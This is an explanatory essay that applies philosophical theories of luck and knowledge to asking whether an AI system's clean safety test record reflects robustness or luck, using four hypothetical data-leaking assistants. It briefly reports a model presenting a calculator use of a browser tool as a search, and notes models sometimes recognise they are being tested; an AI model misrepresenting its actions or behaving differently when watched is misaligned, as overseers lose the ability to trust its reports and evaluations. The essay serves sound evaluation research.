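# Robust or Lucky: Judging AI Safety That Depends on Which Inputs Arrive

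## Four assistants with the same clean test record

Developers usually test an AI system for harmful behaviour before they release it, and some systems pass without a single failure. The same clean record can come from a robust system, which would also have behaved safely on somewhat different inputs, or from a lucky one, which would have failed on slightly different inputs that the test happened not to include.

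"Input" here means everything the system receives before it acts: the request, standing instructions, the earlier conversation, files and facts about the user. An outcome is safe if the system did no harm of the specified kind in the case that actually occurred. Robustness is what philosophers call a modal property, meaning that it concerns what could or would have happened as well as what did.

Some systems' safety depends heavily on their input. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes an experiment on six language models that could act through software tools. Each was tested with three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's request. One was neutral, one stressed safety, and one encouraged the model to use its tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used the tools safely in 73% of cases under the safety version but only 16% under the version that encouraged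 tool use. For Anthropic's Claude, the range was 74% to 95%. If a company had tested GPT-5.2 only with the safety version, its results would have been a poor guide to the model's behaviour under the other two. Still, an instruction to be careful is a good reason for a system to behave more carefully. Dependence on an incidental feature such as formatting is more troubling, because it should make no difference to whether the behaviour is safe.

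### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a given text. It consists of layers of simple numerical units, and the strengths of the connections between them determine how it responds to an input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples and then refine it, partly by rewarding desirable outputs. They do not write its rules by hand, so an inspector cannot find out how it will treat an unusual request just by reading the code. People usually use a model as part of a larger system, which may contain several models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, content processing and access to the web.

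The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the software turns the model's output into a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. This process is called sampling. Suppose that, for some request, the chance of sampling a harmful answer is 0.0001. Then about one run in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer, even if the request and the model stay the same.

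Developers can remove the deliberate randomness by having the software always take the most probable token, but in practice the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. Other users' traffic can therefore change the answer to a given question.

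### Test prompts and real requests

A test set is a fixed collection of inputs with a way of marking the answers. An input distribution is how often each kind of input arrives in a given setting. The distribution an evaluator chooses for a test seldom matches the one the public produces after release.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes the usual test prompts as a mixture of synthetic requests, handwritten ones, and real ones chosen for being difficult or provocative. This mixture is useful for stress-testing but much less useful for estimating how often a released model will misbehave, because it can miss whole kinds of use, it overstates the share of difficult or provocative requests, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world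 usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures arise only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

One obvious fix is to test on real conversations. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the rate after the new model's release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is good for rates this small. But they badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated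 environment and the real one, not to a change in what users were asking. Evidently, a test can reuse real users' messages and still leave out other things that affect the model.

### The assistants

In this example, four general-purpose assistants have access to a company's files, and an answer is unsafe if it discloses confidential data. A developer gives all four the same 1,000 test prompts, and none of them produces an unsafe answer.

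Assistant A has no known failing input. Such an input may or may not exist.

Assistant B fails whenever a request arrives in a certain code template, a fixed layout of brackets and labels of the kind programs use to pass text to each other. No test prompt has this layout, but 1 in 5,000 real requests does.

Assistant C has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each request, regardless of what the request is.

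Assistant D fails only on an input that nobody can currently produce, such as one containing the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor.

| Assistant | What makes it fail | Unsafe answers on the 1,000 test prompts | Expected unsafe answers in 1,000,000 real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing known | 0 | No known basis for a figure |
| B | A code template, in 1 of 5,000 real requests | 0 | 200 |
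| C | Chance, 1 in 10,000 on every request | 0 | 100 |
| D | An input nobody can produce | 0 | 0, for as long as nobody can produce it |

The clean record does almost nothing to tell the four assistants apart. B and D could not have failed on these prompts, A has no known way of failing, and C had about a 90% chance of passing. If an evaluator starts by giving an unlabelled assistant a 25% chance of being each of the four, and treats A as certain to pass, the clean result should lower the probability that it is C to about 23% and raise the probability of each of the others to about 26%.

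Running the same prompts again would help reveal failures only in C. A hundred repetitions would give 100,000 answers, and C should fail in about ten of them. B would pass every time because the template would still be missing from the prompts.

B and C also harm users differently. B's 200 expected failures all affect people who use the template. If a programmer's software wraps every request in the template, B never answers safely, while most other users never see it fail. A user can avoid the failure by rewriting the request without the template, but not by resending it. C's 100 failures are scattered across all users. If a user gets an unsafe answer and resends the same request, the second answer will almost certainly be safe, but the developer has no distinctive layout to filter out.

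B resembles well-documented cases in machine learning, so it is less contrived than it may look. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid from chest x-rays, an example modelled on a study by DeGrave and colleagues. The x-rays of patients with Covid come from one public collection and those of patients without it from another. The collections also differ in irrelevant ways, such as how much space is left above the patient's shoulders. The model learns to rely on that space and scores excellently in testing, because the test x-rays contain the same difference. It does worse in a hospital that positions its patients differently. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the template around a question typically has more influence than the question itself on the scores from which a language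 model computes its token probabilities. Their result concerns scores in general, not unsafe answers, so it supports the possibility of an assistant like B without showing how common one would be.

### The stopped clock

The standard philosophical example of success by luck is a stopped clock. Cambridge University Press' *knowing what knowing is* (2018) traces it to Bertrand Russell's 1948 book *Human Knowledge*. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, a person sees a clock that reads noon and comes to believe that it is noon. It is noon, but the clock broke exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true, and the person has good reason for it because clocks are usually right, but most philosophers deny that the person knows the time. If the person had looked a few minutes earlier or later, they would have formed the same belief and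 been wrong.

Those other glances are nearby cases, meaning ways things could have gone that differ little from what happened. Philosophers usually call them close possible worlds, and those who study knowledge have used them to build formal tests for luck. Closeness depends on how much of the world would have to be different, not simply on how similar two pieces of data look. Vandenburgh points out that if a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, the case is intuitively very close to the actual one, although almost every pixel of the x-ray may change. Conversely, a hacker might put a perfect copy of a sick patient's x-ray in a healthy patient's file. The images would be identical, but a great deal about the world would have to be different for that to happen. The same goes for written requests. A differently worded question can be a close case because the user might easily have asked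 it, while a string one character away from the original might be a distant case because no user would ever type it.

Suppose an inspector checks the stopped clock at noon every day for 1,000 days and gets a correct reading each time. Another 1,000 days of noon checks would add nothing, but a single check at five past twelve would show that the clock has stopped. B's test has the same weakness because every prompt comes from the part of the input distribution where B behaves well. C is like a clock that runs properly but very occasionally shows the wrong time for no reason that anyone can find.

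The comparison with Russell's clock has two limits. First, reading a clock is a sound way to learn the time, and the problem in Russell's case came from the surroundings. Vandenburgh notes that when a model relies on the wrong feature, the dependence on luck is part of the process itself. Second, Russell was writing about what a person believes, but the question here is how the assistants behave, so a test designed for lucky beliefs needs some adapting before it applies to lucky behavior.

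### Two meanings of "safety", two of "sensitivity"

Epistemology and AI research share two words and mean different things by them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field is best understood as research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Definitions of safety as a property of a system vary more. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, separates safety (not causing harm) from robustness (staying reliable under non-ideal conditions), and adds that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes robustness part of safety, which it defines as avoiding unintended harm "despite uncertainties in inputs, goals, training data, or deployment conditions". B can be safe throughout its test without being robust on the survey's definition, but on the second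 definition it was never safe, whatever its record. The term "safe outcome", applied to a particular case, avoids this dispute because B's test answers were safe outcomes on either definition.

Under the safety condition in epistemology, a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. This condition does not concern harm. If an engineer has watched an assistant leak data in every one of a hundred varied trials, the engineer's belief that the assistant is dangerous may meet the safety condition.

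"Sensitivity" is easier to misread, because it tends to be a fault in one field and a merit in the other. Liu and Chu define prompt sensitivity as how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of its prompt, and treat it as a threat to reliability. More generally, input sensitivity is how much a system's behaviour changes when a feature of the input changes. This can be good, since an assistant ought to respond differently when an employee asks for a payroll file than when a stranger does. It is bad when the feature is incidental, as B's template is.

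A belief should satisfy the philosopher Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition, which requires that the person would not have held the belief had it been false. The belief based on the stopped clock fails this condition because the person would have believed it was noon even if it had not been. One could say the clock is faulty because its hands do not respond to the time, the one thing they should respond to. B has the opposite problem, since it responds to something it should ignore.

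### What depends on the label

Whether a clean record was robust or lucky matters because people still rely on the record when public use no longer resembles the test. According to OpenAI, a major product change, a new tool, a world event or the season can shift the mix of conversations a model receives.

Suppose a popular programming tool adopts B's template, and the template's share of requests rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. B's expected failures per million requests rise from 200 to 20,000, although B has not changed. C's stay at 100. Vandenburgh gives a similar medical case, a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. The mistake hardly matters where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct Covid diagnosis could easily have been wrong.

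D is exposed to a different kind of change, which is somebody working out how to produce the input. Its expected failures stay at zero until then, and afterwards depend on who has the method and how often they use it. A's 1,000 clean answers give no basis for calculating how a new template, a new group of users or a determined attacker would affect it.

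## Asking whether the safe outcome could easily have failed

The person who reads the stopped clock at noon could easily have looked at five past and been wrong. "Easily" is hard to define. Since 1981 philosophers have proposed several exact definitions, first for beliefs and later for events of any kind, and these definitions lead to different verdicts on the four assistants.

### Two conditions on knowledge

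Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint from the 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, argues that knowing something takes more than believing it and being right. Nozick's sensitivity condition adds that if the belief were false, the person would not hold it. Write p for the proposition, B(p) for "the person believes p", ¬ for "not", and □→ for "if this were so, that would be so". The condition is then:

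¬p □→ ¬B(p)

To check it, take the cases most like the actual one in which p is false, and see whether the person still believes p. Less similar cases don't matter. Nozick borrows the example of Henry, who drives through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. Unknown to him, the region is full of papier-mâché copies. If this object had not been a barn, it might well have been a copy, and Henry would still have taken it for a barn, so he does not know that it is one. If the only copies are in another country, he may well know.

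Ernest Sosa turned the condition round in 1999. On Sosa's version of the safety condition, if the person were to believe p, p would be true:

B(p) □→ p

Sosa's conditional looks like Nozick's sensitivity condition with its two halves swapped and negated, but that change can affect whether a conditional of this kind is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the safety condition uses an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which Boris skipped a party to avoid Olga, who would have gone whatever Boris did. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away. Sosa's conditional also has to cover all the close cases in which the person forms the belief in the same way. If only the closest case counted, every true belief would pass, because the case most like the actual one is the actual one.

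Timothy Williamson (2000) and Duncan Pritchard (2005) state the safety condition without a conditional of this kind. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, quotes both. For Williamson, someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". For Pritchard, the belief is true in nearly all, if not all, of the nearby worlds in which the person forms it in the same way. In notation:

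Williamson: in every close case, ¬(B(p) ∧ ¬p)

Pritchard: in nearly all close cases where B(p), p

Williamson allows no false beliefs in close cases, while Pritchard at first allowed a few. Pritchard later tightened his view, ruling out false beliefs in the closest cases and allowing a few in less close ones.

Another difference matters more for anyone who wants to use the condition as a test. Williamson holds that, to decide which cases are similar enough to count, we must partly rely on our judgement about whether someone knows. Bogardus leaves this version aside because it makes counterexamples impossible. An evaluator should probably do the same, because you won't learn much from the comparison if you must already know whether a record was lucky before you can choose the cases.

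### Where the two conditions part

In an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to give the correct reading of 38°C. In the closest case in which her temperature is different, her son distracts her before she can read the thermometer, and she forms no belief. Mary therefore meets Nozick's sensitivity condition. But in another close case she does read the thermometer and it misleads her, so her belief fails the safety condition.

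A belief can also meet the safety condition but fail Nozick's sensitivity condition. Suppose the developer of assistant A concludes from its 1,000 clean answers that A has no flaw like B's. If A had such a flaw, triggered by a layout missing from the test, the answers would have been just as clean and the developer would have believed the same thing, so the belief fails the sensitivity condition. Whether it meets the safety condition depends on how easily A could have acquired such a flaw. If only a bizarre accident in training could have produced one, there is no close case in which the belief is false, so it meets the safety condition.

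Philosophers usually illustrate this point with the belief that one is not a brain in a vat whose experiences are all simulated. A brain in a vat would believe this too, so nobody's belief meets Nozick's sensitivity condition. The belief can still meet the safety condition if such vats are a remote possibility, and many philosophers count this in favour of the safety condition. It is less comforting for the developer, who can pass only with an independent reason to think the flaw is remote.

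### From beliefs to conduct

Both conditions concern beliefs. Pritchard's modal account of luck covers events in general, and an assistant's answer is an event. In the 2005 version, which Carter and Peterson (2017), in *The Modal Account of Luck Revisited*, quote in full, a lucky event is one that did happen, but that fails to happen across a wide range of the worlds most like ours, provided the relevant conditions stay fixed. Writing E for the event:

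E in the actual world, and ¬E in a wide class of close worlds with the same initial conditions

The initial conditions are the facts that set up the event. For a lottery win, they include the fairness of the draw and the purchase of the ticket. If these facts were not held fixed, a win would look fragile merely because the lottery might never have existed. Hill (2022), in *On Luck and Modality*, objects that the account gives no way to decide which facts count as initial conditions.

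In 2005 Pritchard also required a lucky event to matter to the person concerned. *The modal account of luck* (Pritchard, 2014) restates the account without that requirement and, as Hill reports, makes the degree of luck depend on how close the nearest failure is. You are lucky if a sniper's bullet misses you by a metre, and luckier if it misses by a centimetre, because less would have had to change for it to hit.

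The same test carries over to conduct. An outcome is luckily safe if the system did no harm of the specified kind, but would have done so in close cases with the same relevant initial conditions:

Safe in the actual case, and ¬Safe in close cases with the same initial conditions

A belief goes wrong by being false, but an answer can go wrong even when everything in it is true. An accurate payroll file, for example, can still be the wrong thing to send to a stranger. To judge whether an answer is safe, we therefore have to consider harm instead of falsity. We also have to specify which harm, because an assistant could be robust against leaking the payroll and merely lucky never to have leaked the office phone list.

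Nozick's sensitivity condition corresponds only roughly to the requirement here that the assistant would not have sent the file if sending it had been wrong. This is the good kind of input sensitivity, but it differs from robustness because the closest case in which sending the file would be wrong may involve a different person asking.

Cases in which you form no belief don't count against the safety condition for knowledge. You can know that a car is approaching even though you might easily have been watching a squirrel and formed no belief about the car. Similarly, when the condition is applied to conduct, a case in which the assistant refuses to answer counts as safe, as long as the refusal does no harm of the specified kind. An assistant that refuses everything would therefore pass the test, which doesn't measure usefulness.

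Harm, unlike falsity, comes in degrees, and philosophers disagree about whether the stakes should affect how lucky an outcome is. Neil Levy thinks they should. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* illustrates his view by comparing Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, to a poker hand with the same chance of losing and a one-dollar prize. Surviving the roulette seems clearly lucky, but winning the dollar doesn't. On Levy's view, the more an event matters, the smaller the share of close cases that must end in failure for it to count as lucky. E. J. Coffman replies that this would make us lucky to survive every flight we take. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by reporting separately how easily a failure could have happened and how bad it would have been. Pritchard's 2014 version of his account of luck, which leaves out significance, fits this practice well.

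A near miss at an earlier stage can also be mistaken for luck in the answer itself. Bogardus discusses a person drinking clean water beside someone who has just won a lottery and would have poisoned the water if they had lost. Some philosophers conclude that the drinker knows the water is clean even though the belief fails the safety condition. Bogardus argues that the belief meets the condition, because the danger has passed by the time the drinker forms it. (Bogardus does think that some knowledge fails the safety condition, but not for this reason.) Similarly, a company that nearly bought assistant B but bought D at the last minute was perhaps lucky in its purchase, but that does not make each of D's safe answers lucky.

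### Counting the close cases

The definition leaves open how many close cases must fail and how close they must be. Hill distinguishes three readings: by proportion, distance and density.

On the proportion reading, an outcome is luckier when it fails to occur in a larger share of close cases. Suppose a programmer's software puts one request in ten into B's code template, and B has just safely answered a request that didn't use the template. About a tenth of the requests the programmer could easily have sent would have produced a leak. For someone who types questions into a phone and never uses the template, the share is zero. C's share is 1 in 10,000 for everybody, so each of its safe answers looks nearly robust. D's share is zero, and A's is unknown.

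Pritchard suggested in 2005 that an outcome is lucky only if it fails to occur in nearly half or more of the close cases. Hill calls that threshold arbitrary and false, because someone who survives Russian roulette is lucky even though five of the six close cases are survivals. By Pritchard's threshold, neither B's safe answer to the programmer nor C's safe answer to anyone is a matter of luck, which is hard to accept in B's case.

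Whether a safe outcome counts as lucky also depends on whether the outcome is one answer or a whole record. C had about a 90% chance of passing the 1,000-prompt test, so around one rerun in ten would have contained a failure. With about 7,000 prompts, half of the reruns would have contained one. A clean record of that length would reach Pritchard's threshold and count as lucky, although each answer in it would be as secure as those in the shorter test.

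Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, uses this sort of accumulation to argue that being safe from something differs from having a low probability of it. In ordinary speech, if someone is safe from each possible gunman, they are safe from gunmen altogether. That inference fails if "safe" means "at small risk", because small risks add up, but it holds if "safe" means that no close case contains a shooting. In this stricter sense, C is not safe on even one request, though it is nearly safe on the proportion reading.

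The proportion reading also has a mathematical problem. Carter and Peterson point out that there are infinitely many nearby possible worlds, so "most" of them has no clear meaning. Hill gives the example of a lottery winner, Smith, whose car could have been parked in infinitely many slightly different positions. For each position, there is a nearby world in which Smith wins and another in which Smith loses. Both kinds of world are infinite in number, so simple counting cannot show that the losses outnumber the wins.

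The objection is less serious for language models. A model's inputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and worlds that differ only in where somebody parked give the model the same input. But nearly all possible inputs are gibberish that nobody would send, so the evaluator can't just count them and has to weight each by how readily it would arrive.

### Measuring the distance to the nearest failure

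On the distance reading, which Pritchard adopted in 2014, how lucky a safe outcome was depends only on the closest possible failure. The less the world would have had to change for that failure to happen, the luckier the outcome was. If no failure was close, the outcome wasn't lucky.

This reverses the verdict on C. Its nearest failure involves the same user, request and model, and differs only in which tokens the software happened to draw. Because so small a change would cause a failure, every safe answer C gives is very lucky. B's nearest failure is the same question sent in the code template, which the programmer could do more easily than the person with the phone. D's nearest failure needs a factoring method that nobody has, so D looks robust, but publishing such a method would bring the failure much closer.

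Hill objects to the distance reading because a tiny change may itself be very unlikely. In one example, Donald buys a Powerball ticket, matches two of the five white balls and wins nothing. If the other three balls had fallen slightly differently, he would have won a million dollars. Pritchard accepts that worlds like this are close, and uses their closeness to explain why lottery winners are so lucky. By the same measure, Donald must be extremely unlucky to lose. But the odds against matching all five white balls are about 11.7 million to one, and hardly anyone would think Donald had terrible luck.

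Like Donald's loss, each of C's safe answers was by far the most likely result, but a small change in circumstances could have produced a very different one. If it is absurd to call Donald terribly unlucky, it is equally absurd to call C's user terribly lucky every time a request goes well.

One reply from defenders of distance is that Donald really is less lucky than someone who matched no balls. Hill agrees, since Donald still had a 1 in 47,905 chance after the first two balls. But this only shows which loser was unluckier, and the distance reading still greatly overstates Donald's bad luck.

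A second reply is that closeness is meant to be distinct from probability. Pritchard argues that you can't know your ticket has lost from the odds alone, but you can know it by reading the result in a newspaper, even though newspapers misprint results more often than tickets win. His explanation is that a win needs only a few balls to fall differently, whereas a misprint has to get past several editors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the safety condition raises the obvious doubt that a glitch in the typesetting machine might require a smaller change than seven lottery balls falling differently. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) goes further and argues that appealing to possible worlds gives Pritchard's view no advantage over one based on probability.

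Williamson's more useful reply is that a case can be distant because it breaks a trend, even if no law of nature forbids it. Sixty golfers could all score a hole-in-one on the same hole, but so many swings, spins and gusts of wind would have to work out at once that the case is remote. The same reasoning helps with D. Suppose D fails on a prime factor 300 digits long. A user mashing the number keys might type it by accident, but all 300 digits would have to come out right, so the case is remote even if someone who thinks like a lottery player could say it is only a few keystrokes away. The reply helps much less with C, whose failure may take only a single unlucky draw. If we called that draw remote just because it is improbable, we would no longer be measuring distance separately from probability.

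### Looking beyond the nearest cases

Carter and Peterson instead object that the usual modal account considers only the nearest worlds. In their main example, a yacht club holds a lottery with 100 winning tickets, and you win £1,000. They set the total number of tickets so that your win only just counts as lucky; one or two more winning tickets would have made it too easy to count as lucky. A golf club holds a lottery with the same numbers, but its members also win £1,000 if one of them wins next year's British Open. They are amateurs, so this is a more remote possibility than drawing a winning ticket, but it gives you another way to win. Carter and Peterson conclude that winning at the golf club is less lucky, and just fails to count as lucky at all. An account confined to the nearest worlds has to treat the two wins alike.

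They also give an example about a train from Edinburgh to London that usually runs late. A passenger who sees that it is late at Peterborough can change to a fast coach and still arrive on time. The passenger's on-time arrival is therefore less lucky than the train's. This example seems to isolate the point less well than the golf club does, because a usually late train's late runs are surely among the nearest cases, and the usual account can already handle those.

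In a similar pair of assistants, both fail on the same small share of the rewordings an English-speaking user might have typed, but one also fails on every request in French. If the user always writes in English, French requests are a little further from what the user actually typed than the English rewordings are. A verdict based only on the nearest cases would therefore be the same for both assistants, even though the difference would matter to a company about to open an office in Lyon. Counting more distant cases wouldn't solve the problem, because the same example could be rebuilt with failures just beyond the new boundary.

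Carter and Peterson's solution is to include all possible worlds but give less weight to distant ones. At each distance x from the actual world, d(E, x) is the density of worlds in which event E occurs, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The weight w(x) is close to 1 for the nearest worlds and falls towards 0 with distance. Their measure is:

ml(E) = ∫ w(x) · (1 − d(E, x)) dx, taken from x = 0 to infinity

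The term 1 − d(E, x) is the density of failures at that distance, so a higher total means a luckier event. If E occurs everywhere, the total is zero. Using density also resolves the objection about infinity. There are as many perfect squares as positive integers, but the squares get scarcer the further one counts. In the same way, losing worlds can be denser than winning ones even if there are infinitely many of each. The measure gives sensible results in the lottery, where Smith is very lucky to win and Donald is only slightly unlucky to lose.

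For the assistants, a sum over a few bands can replace the integral. Suppose the programmer has received one safe answer to a request without the template. Fresh samples on the same input get a weight of 1, other requests the programmer could easily have sent get 0.5, and cases in which somebody has factored D's number get 0.01. Suppose also that D receives the factors and fails in a tenth of those last cases. B's score is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.051. The other scores are calculated the same way.

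| Assistant | Unsafe share of the programmer's likely requests | Nearest unsafe case | Weighted density of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unknown | Unknown | No basis for a figure |
| B | 1 in 10 | The same question in the template | 0.051 |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | The same input with a different sample | 0.000151 |
| D | 0 | Somebody factors the number and sends the factors | 0.001 |

The ranking of C and D depends heavily on the weight given to the remote band, which nobody knows how to set. With a weight of 0.01, D's safe answer scores as more than six times as lucky as C's. If the weight is 0.0001, D's score falls to 0.00001 and C's is fifteen times as high. B scores far above both with either weight.

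Hill has a more basic objection to including every possible world, which arises from an example by Jennifer Lackey. Sophie buries treasure in the only patch of an island where roses will grow. A month later Vincent, who knows nothing about the treasure, digs there to plant a rose bush and finds it. The find seems lucky, but it was almost bound to happen given where they both wanted to dig. Carter and Peterson explain the luck by pointing to the many worlds in which Vincent never visited the island or was dead. Hill replies that these worlds are irrelevant. If they counted, nearly everything anyone does would be very lucky, even raising an arm, because in so many worlds the person was never born. Pritchard responds to Lackey that once the details guarantee the find, Vincent is fortunate and not lucky.

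### The reading that works best here

The density reading is best suited to judging AI systems if it keeps Pritchard's restriction to cases with the same relevant initial conditions. Hill describes this combination as the obvious next step for a modal account. It excludes worlds in which Vincent is dead or nobody built the assistant. Unlike the distance reading, it doesn't treat one improbable failure nearby as decisive, but it can still take into account a cluster of failures just beyond the nearest cases, such as the requests in French.

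Two changes make it more usable. The evaluator should give the density of failures at each distance and leave out the total, which depends on largely invented weights. The bands should also be based on what could easily have happened, not on a general impression of similarity. Bogardus warns that such impressions mislead, citing a well-known example about President Nixon and the nuclear button. The natural judgement is that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a war, even though a world where the wiring fails would be much more like ours than one with a nuclear war. Likewise, B's template may look nothing like an ordinary question, but the programmer only has to change a software setting to use it.

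On this reading, B's safe answer to the programmer was lucky, because failures are dense among the requests the same person could easily have sent. B's answer to the person with the phone was not lucky, as long as the template is out of that user's reach. C has failures even in the closest band, but they are so rare that a single safe answer owes little to luck. A run of 10,000 safe answers would owe a good deal to luck, because C would produce one only about 37% of the time. D has no failures in any close band until somebody learns to factor the number. A's failure densities are unknown in every band, so its clean record can't yet be called either robust or lucky.

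## Comparing the modal test with chance, control and credit

The modal account explains luck by how easily things could have gone otherwise. The main alternatives explain it by how improbable the event was or how little control anyone had over it. Credit is a separate question of whether a success came from the agent's own competence. A safe outcome can be lucky on one account of luck and not on another, so an evaluator needs to know where the accounts differ.

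### Luck as improbability

On the simplest probability account, an event that matters to someone is lucky if it was objectively unlikely just before it happened. The philosopher Steven Hales, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks this is how most scientists and mathematicians understand luck. The account fits lotteries, and it explains why winning a lottery is luckier than winning the same sum on a coin toss. Nicholas Rescher puts it in a formula:

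luck = S × (1 − P(E))

S is how much the event matters, and P(E) is how probable it was beforehand. If S is 1, the scores for the programmer's safe answers from B, C and D equal the unsafe shares on the proportion reading of the modal account.

The best objection is that some lucky events are highly probable. A skilled fighter might be hunted by billions of mercenaries. Each attempt on her life will probably fail, but one of them is almost bound to succeed. If one succeeds by a fluke, she is unlucky to die, although her death was very likely. Similarly, C will almost certainly leak something in a million requests, yet the customer whose file it leaks seems unlucky. A defender can reply that we should describe the event more narrowly, because it was nearly certain that somebody's file would leak but very unlikely that this customer's would. This reply works, but the account then gives a verdict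 only once the evaluator has specified exactly which event to judge.

McKinnon applies the idea to a series of events instead of a single one. If a basketball player who normally makes 90% of her free throws makes 97 out of 100, seven of those were due to luck, though nobody can tell which seven. C should fail once in 10,000 answers, so 10,000 answers without a failure is one failure better than expected, and nobody can tell which answer avoided failure by luck. This approach suits test records well, but the evaluator must already know the expected failure rate, which the test is often meant to measure.

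Another version measures probability by a person's evidence. Stoutenburg, in *The Epistemic Analysis of Luck*, argues that an event is at least slightly lucky for someone unless their evidence guaranteed it, so the same event can be lucky for one person and not for another. Stoutenburg considers a drinker who opens a can of Cherry Coke without knowing that a factory accident has poisoned all the other cans in the region. The drinker's evidence made survival look as likely as usual, so the survival seems hardly lucky. Stoutenburg replies that it was still not guaranteed, and that it is luckier than surviving an ordinary drink because it matters far more. But this explains the extra luck by the importance of surviving, when the poisoned cans should explain it.

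An evaluator who uses the evidence version would also confuse a system's fragility with people's ignorance of it. Each safe answer from A would be somewhat lucky for its developer, because the developer has no guarantee about the next one. Further testing could reduce that luck without changing A.

### Luck as lack of control

On the lack-of-control account, you are lucky to win a lottery because you don't control the draw. But nobody controls the sunrise either, and we aren't lucky each morning that the sun comes up.

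Wayne Riggs answers that an uncontrolled event isn't lucky for someone who has exploited it. In his example, two prisoners await execution by captors who believe that an eclipse is a divine order to stop. Only one prisoner knows about this belief and that an eclipse is due at the appointed hour. When the captors release them both, only the prisoner who didn't know has been lucky. E. J. Coffman objects with the case of someone who lives underground and doesn't know that their home runs on solar power. They neither control the sunrise nor exploit it, but it still seems wrong to call them lucky every morning when the sun rises.

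Fernando Broncano-Berrocal distinguishes two kinds of control. You have effective control over something if you can competently bring it into the state you want. You have tracking control if you monitor it and are ready to act on what you find, like an alert pilot while the autopilot flies the plane. An event is lucky if you lack the kind of control the situation requires.

D's developer doesn't make large numbers hard to factor, and so lacks effective control over the fact that keeps D safe. But a developer who follows the research on factoring, and would withdraw D as soon as somebody found a method, has tracking control. A developer who has never heard of factoring has neither kind of control, and on this account is lucky every day that D stays safe. That sounds odd for the same reason Coffman's case does. Defenders of the account can point out that we call people lucky to live where there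 are no earthquakes, even if they have never thought about it.

Lackey also argues that an event can be lucky even when it is under someone's control. In her example, a demolition worker presses a button and brings down a warehouse as planned, but only because the current has come back by accident after a mouse chewed through the wires. Coffman and Neil Levy reply that luck in the conditions for an action does not automatically make the action lucky. A lifeguard who happens to arrive early may be lucky to be there when a swimmer gets into trouble, but a competent rescue is not itself lucky. Another reply, based on Broncano-Berrocal's distinction, is that the worker had effective control over the explosion but lacked tracking control because nobody had checked the wires.

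### A find that was nearly bound to happen

In *What luck is not* (2008), Jennifer Lackey argues against both the control account and the modal account. Her best-known example is Vincent, who digs up Sophie's treasure because they both chose the only spot on the island where roses would grow. Because the find was nearly bound to happen, the example is also a problem for the probability account.

Levy (2009) replies in *What, and where, luck is* that Lackey misplaces the luck. Vincent and Sophie were lucky to have matching tastes and attachments, but given those, the find was merely fortunate. In Levy's sense, a fortunate event has luck among its recent causes but is not itself lucky, and people easily confuse fortunate events with lucky ones.

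Stoutenburg doubts that luck and fortune are different things. "I was lucky to win that award" and "I was fortunate to win that award" seem to mean the same, which suggests that the two words express one concept. Levy could still be right if he could explain why people confuse luck with fortune, but his explanation requires Vincent's tastes to be a matter of luck. People keep their settled tastes in most close worlds, so these tastes are not lucky by the modal test. Levy therefore also counts a trait as lucky if it varies widely within some relevant group of people. Stoutenburg objects that "luck" now covers two different things, events that could easily have gone otherwise and traits that are uncommon. Ordinary speakers can tell these apart, so it is hard to believe that they keep mistaking one for the other.

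Stoutenburg seems right about the English words, but Levy's distinction is still useful to an evaluator. Suppose a company runs B behind a mail gateway that converts every message to plain text, because years ago somebody needed to print them. The conversion destroys the code template, so B never receives it and never leaks. Nobody planned this protection, and the company seems as lucky as Vincent, although a leak was never likely while the gateway was running.

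The modal account can explain part of this. If the company could easily have replaced the gateway, a leak was closer than it looked. But if other departments depend on the gateway and would never allow its removal, Lackey's problem remains. The coincidence still seems lucky, because the gateway and B's flaw have separate causes and nobody brought them together on purpose. An evaluator who asked only how close the failures were would miss this, and might not think to warn the company against removing the gateway.

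### Lotteries and what closeness adds

An improbable event can still be close, as with Donald's lottery ticket. *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard, 2022) describes an imaginary lottery that everyone has to enter and whose "winner" dies horribly. Each person's chance of dying is tiny, but Pritchard concludes that everyone is at high risk because the death is so close.

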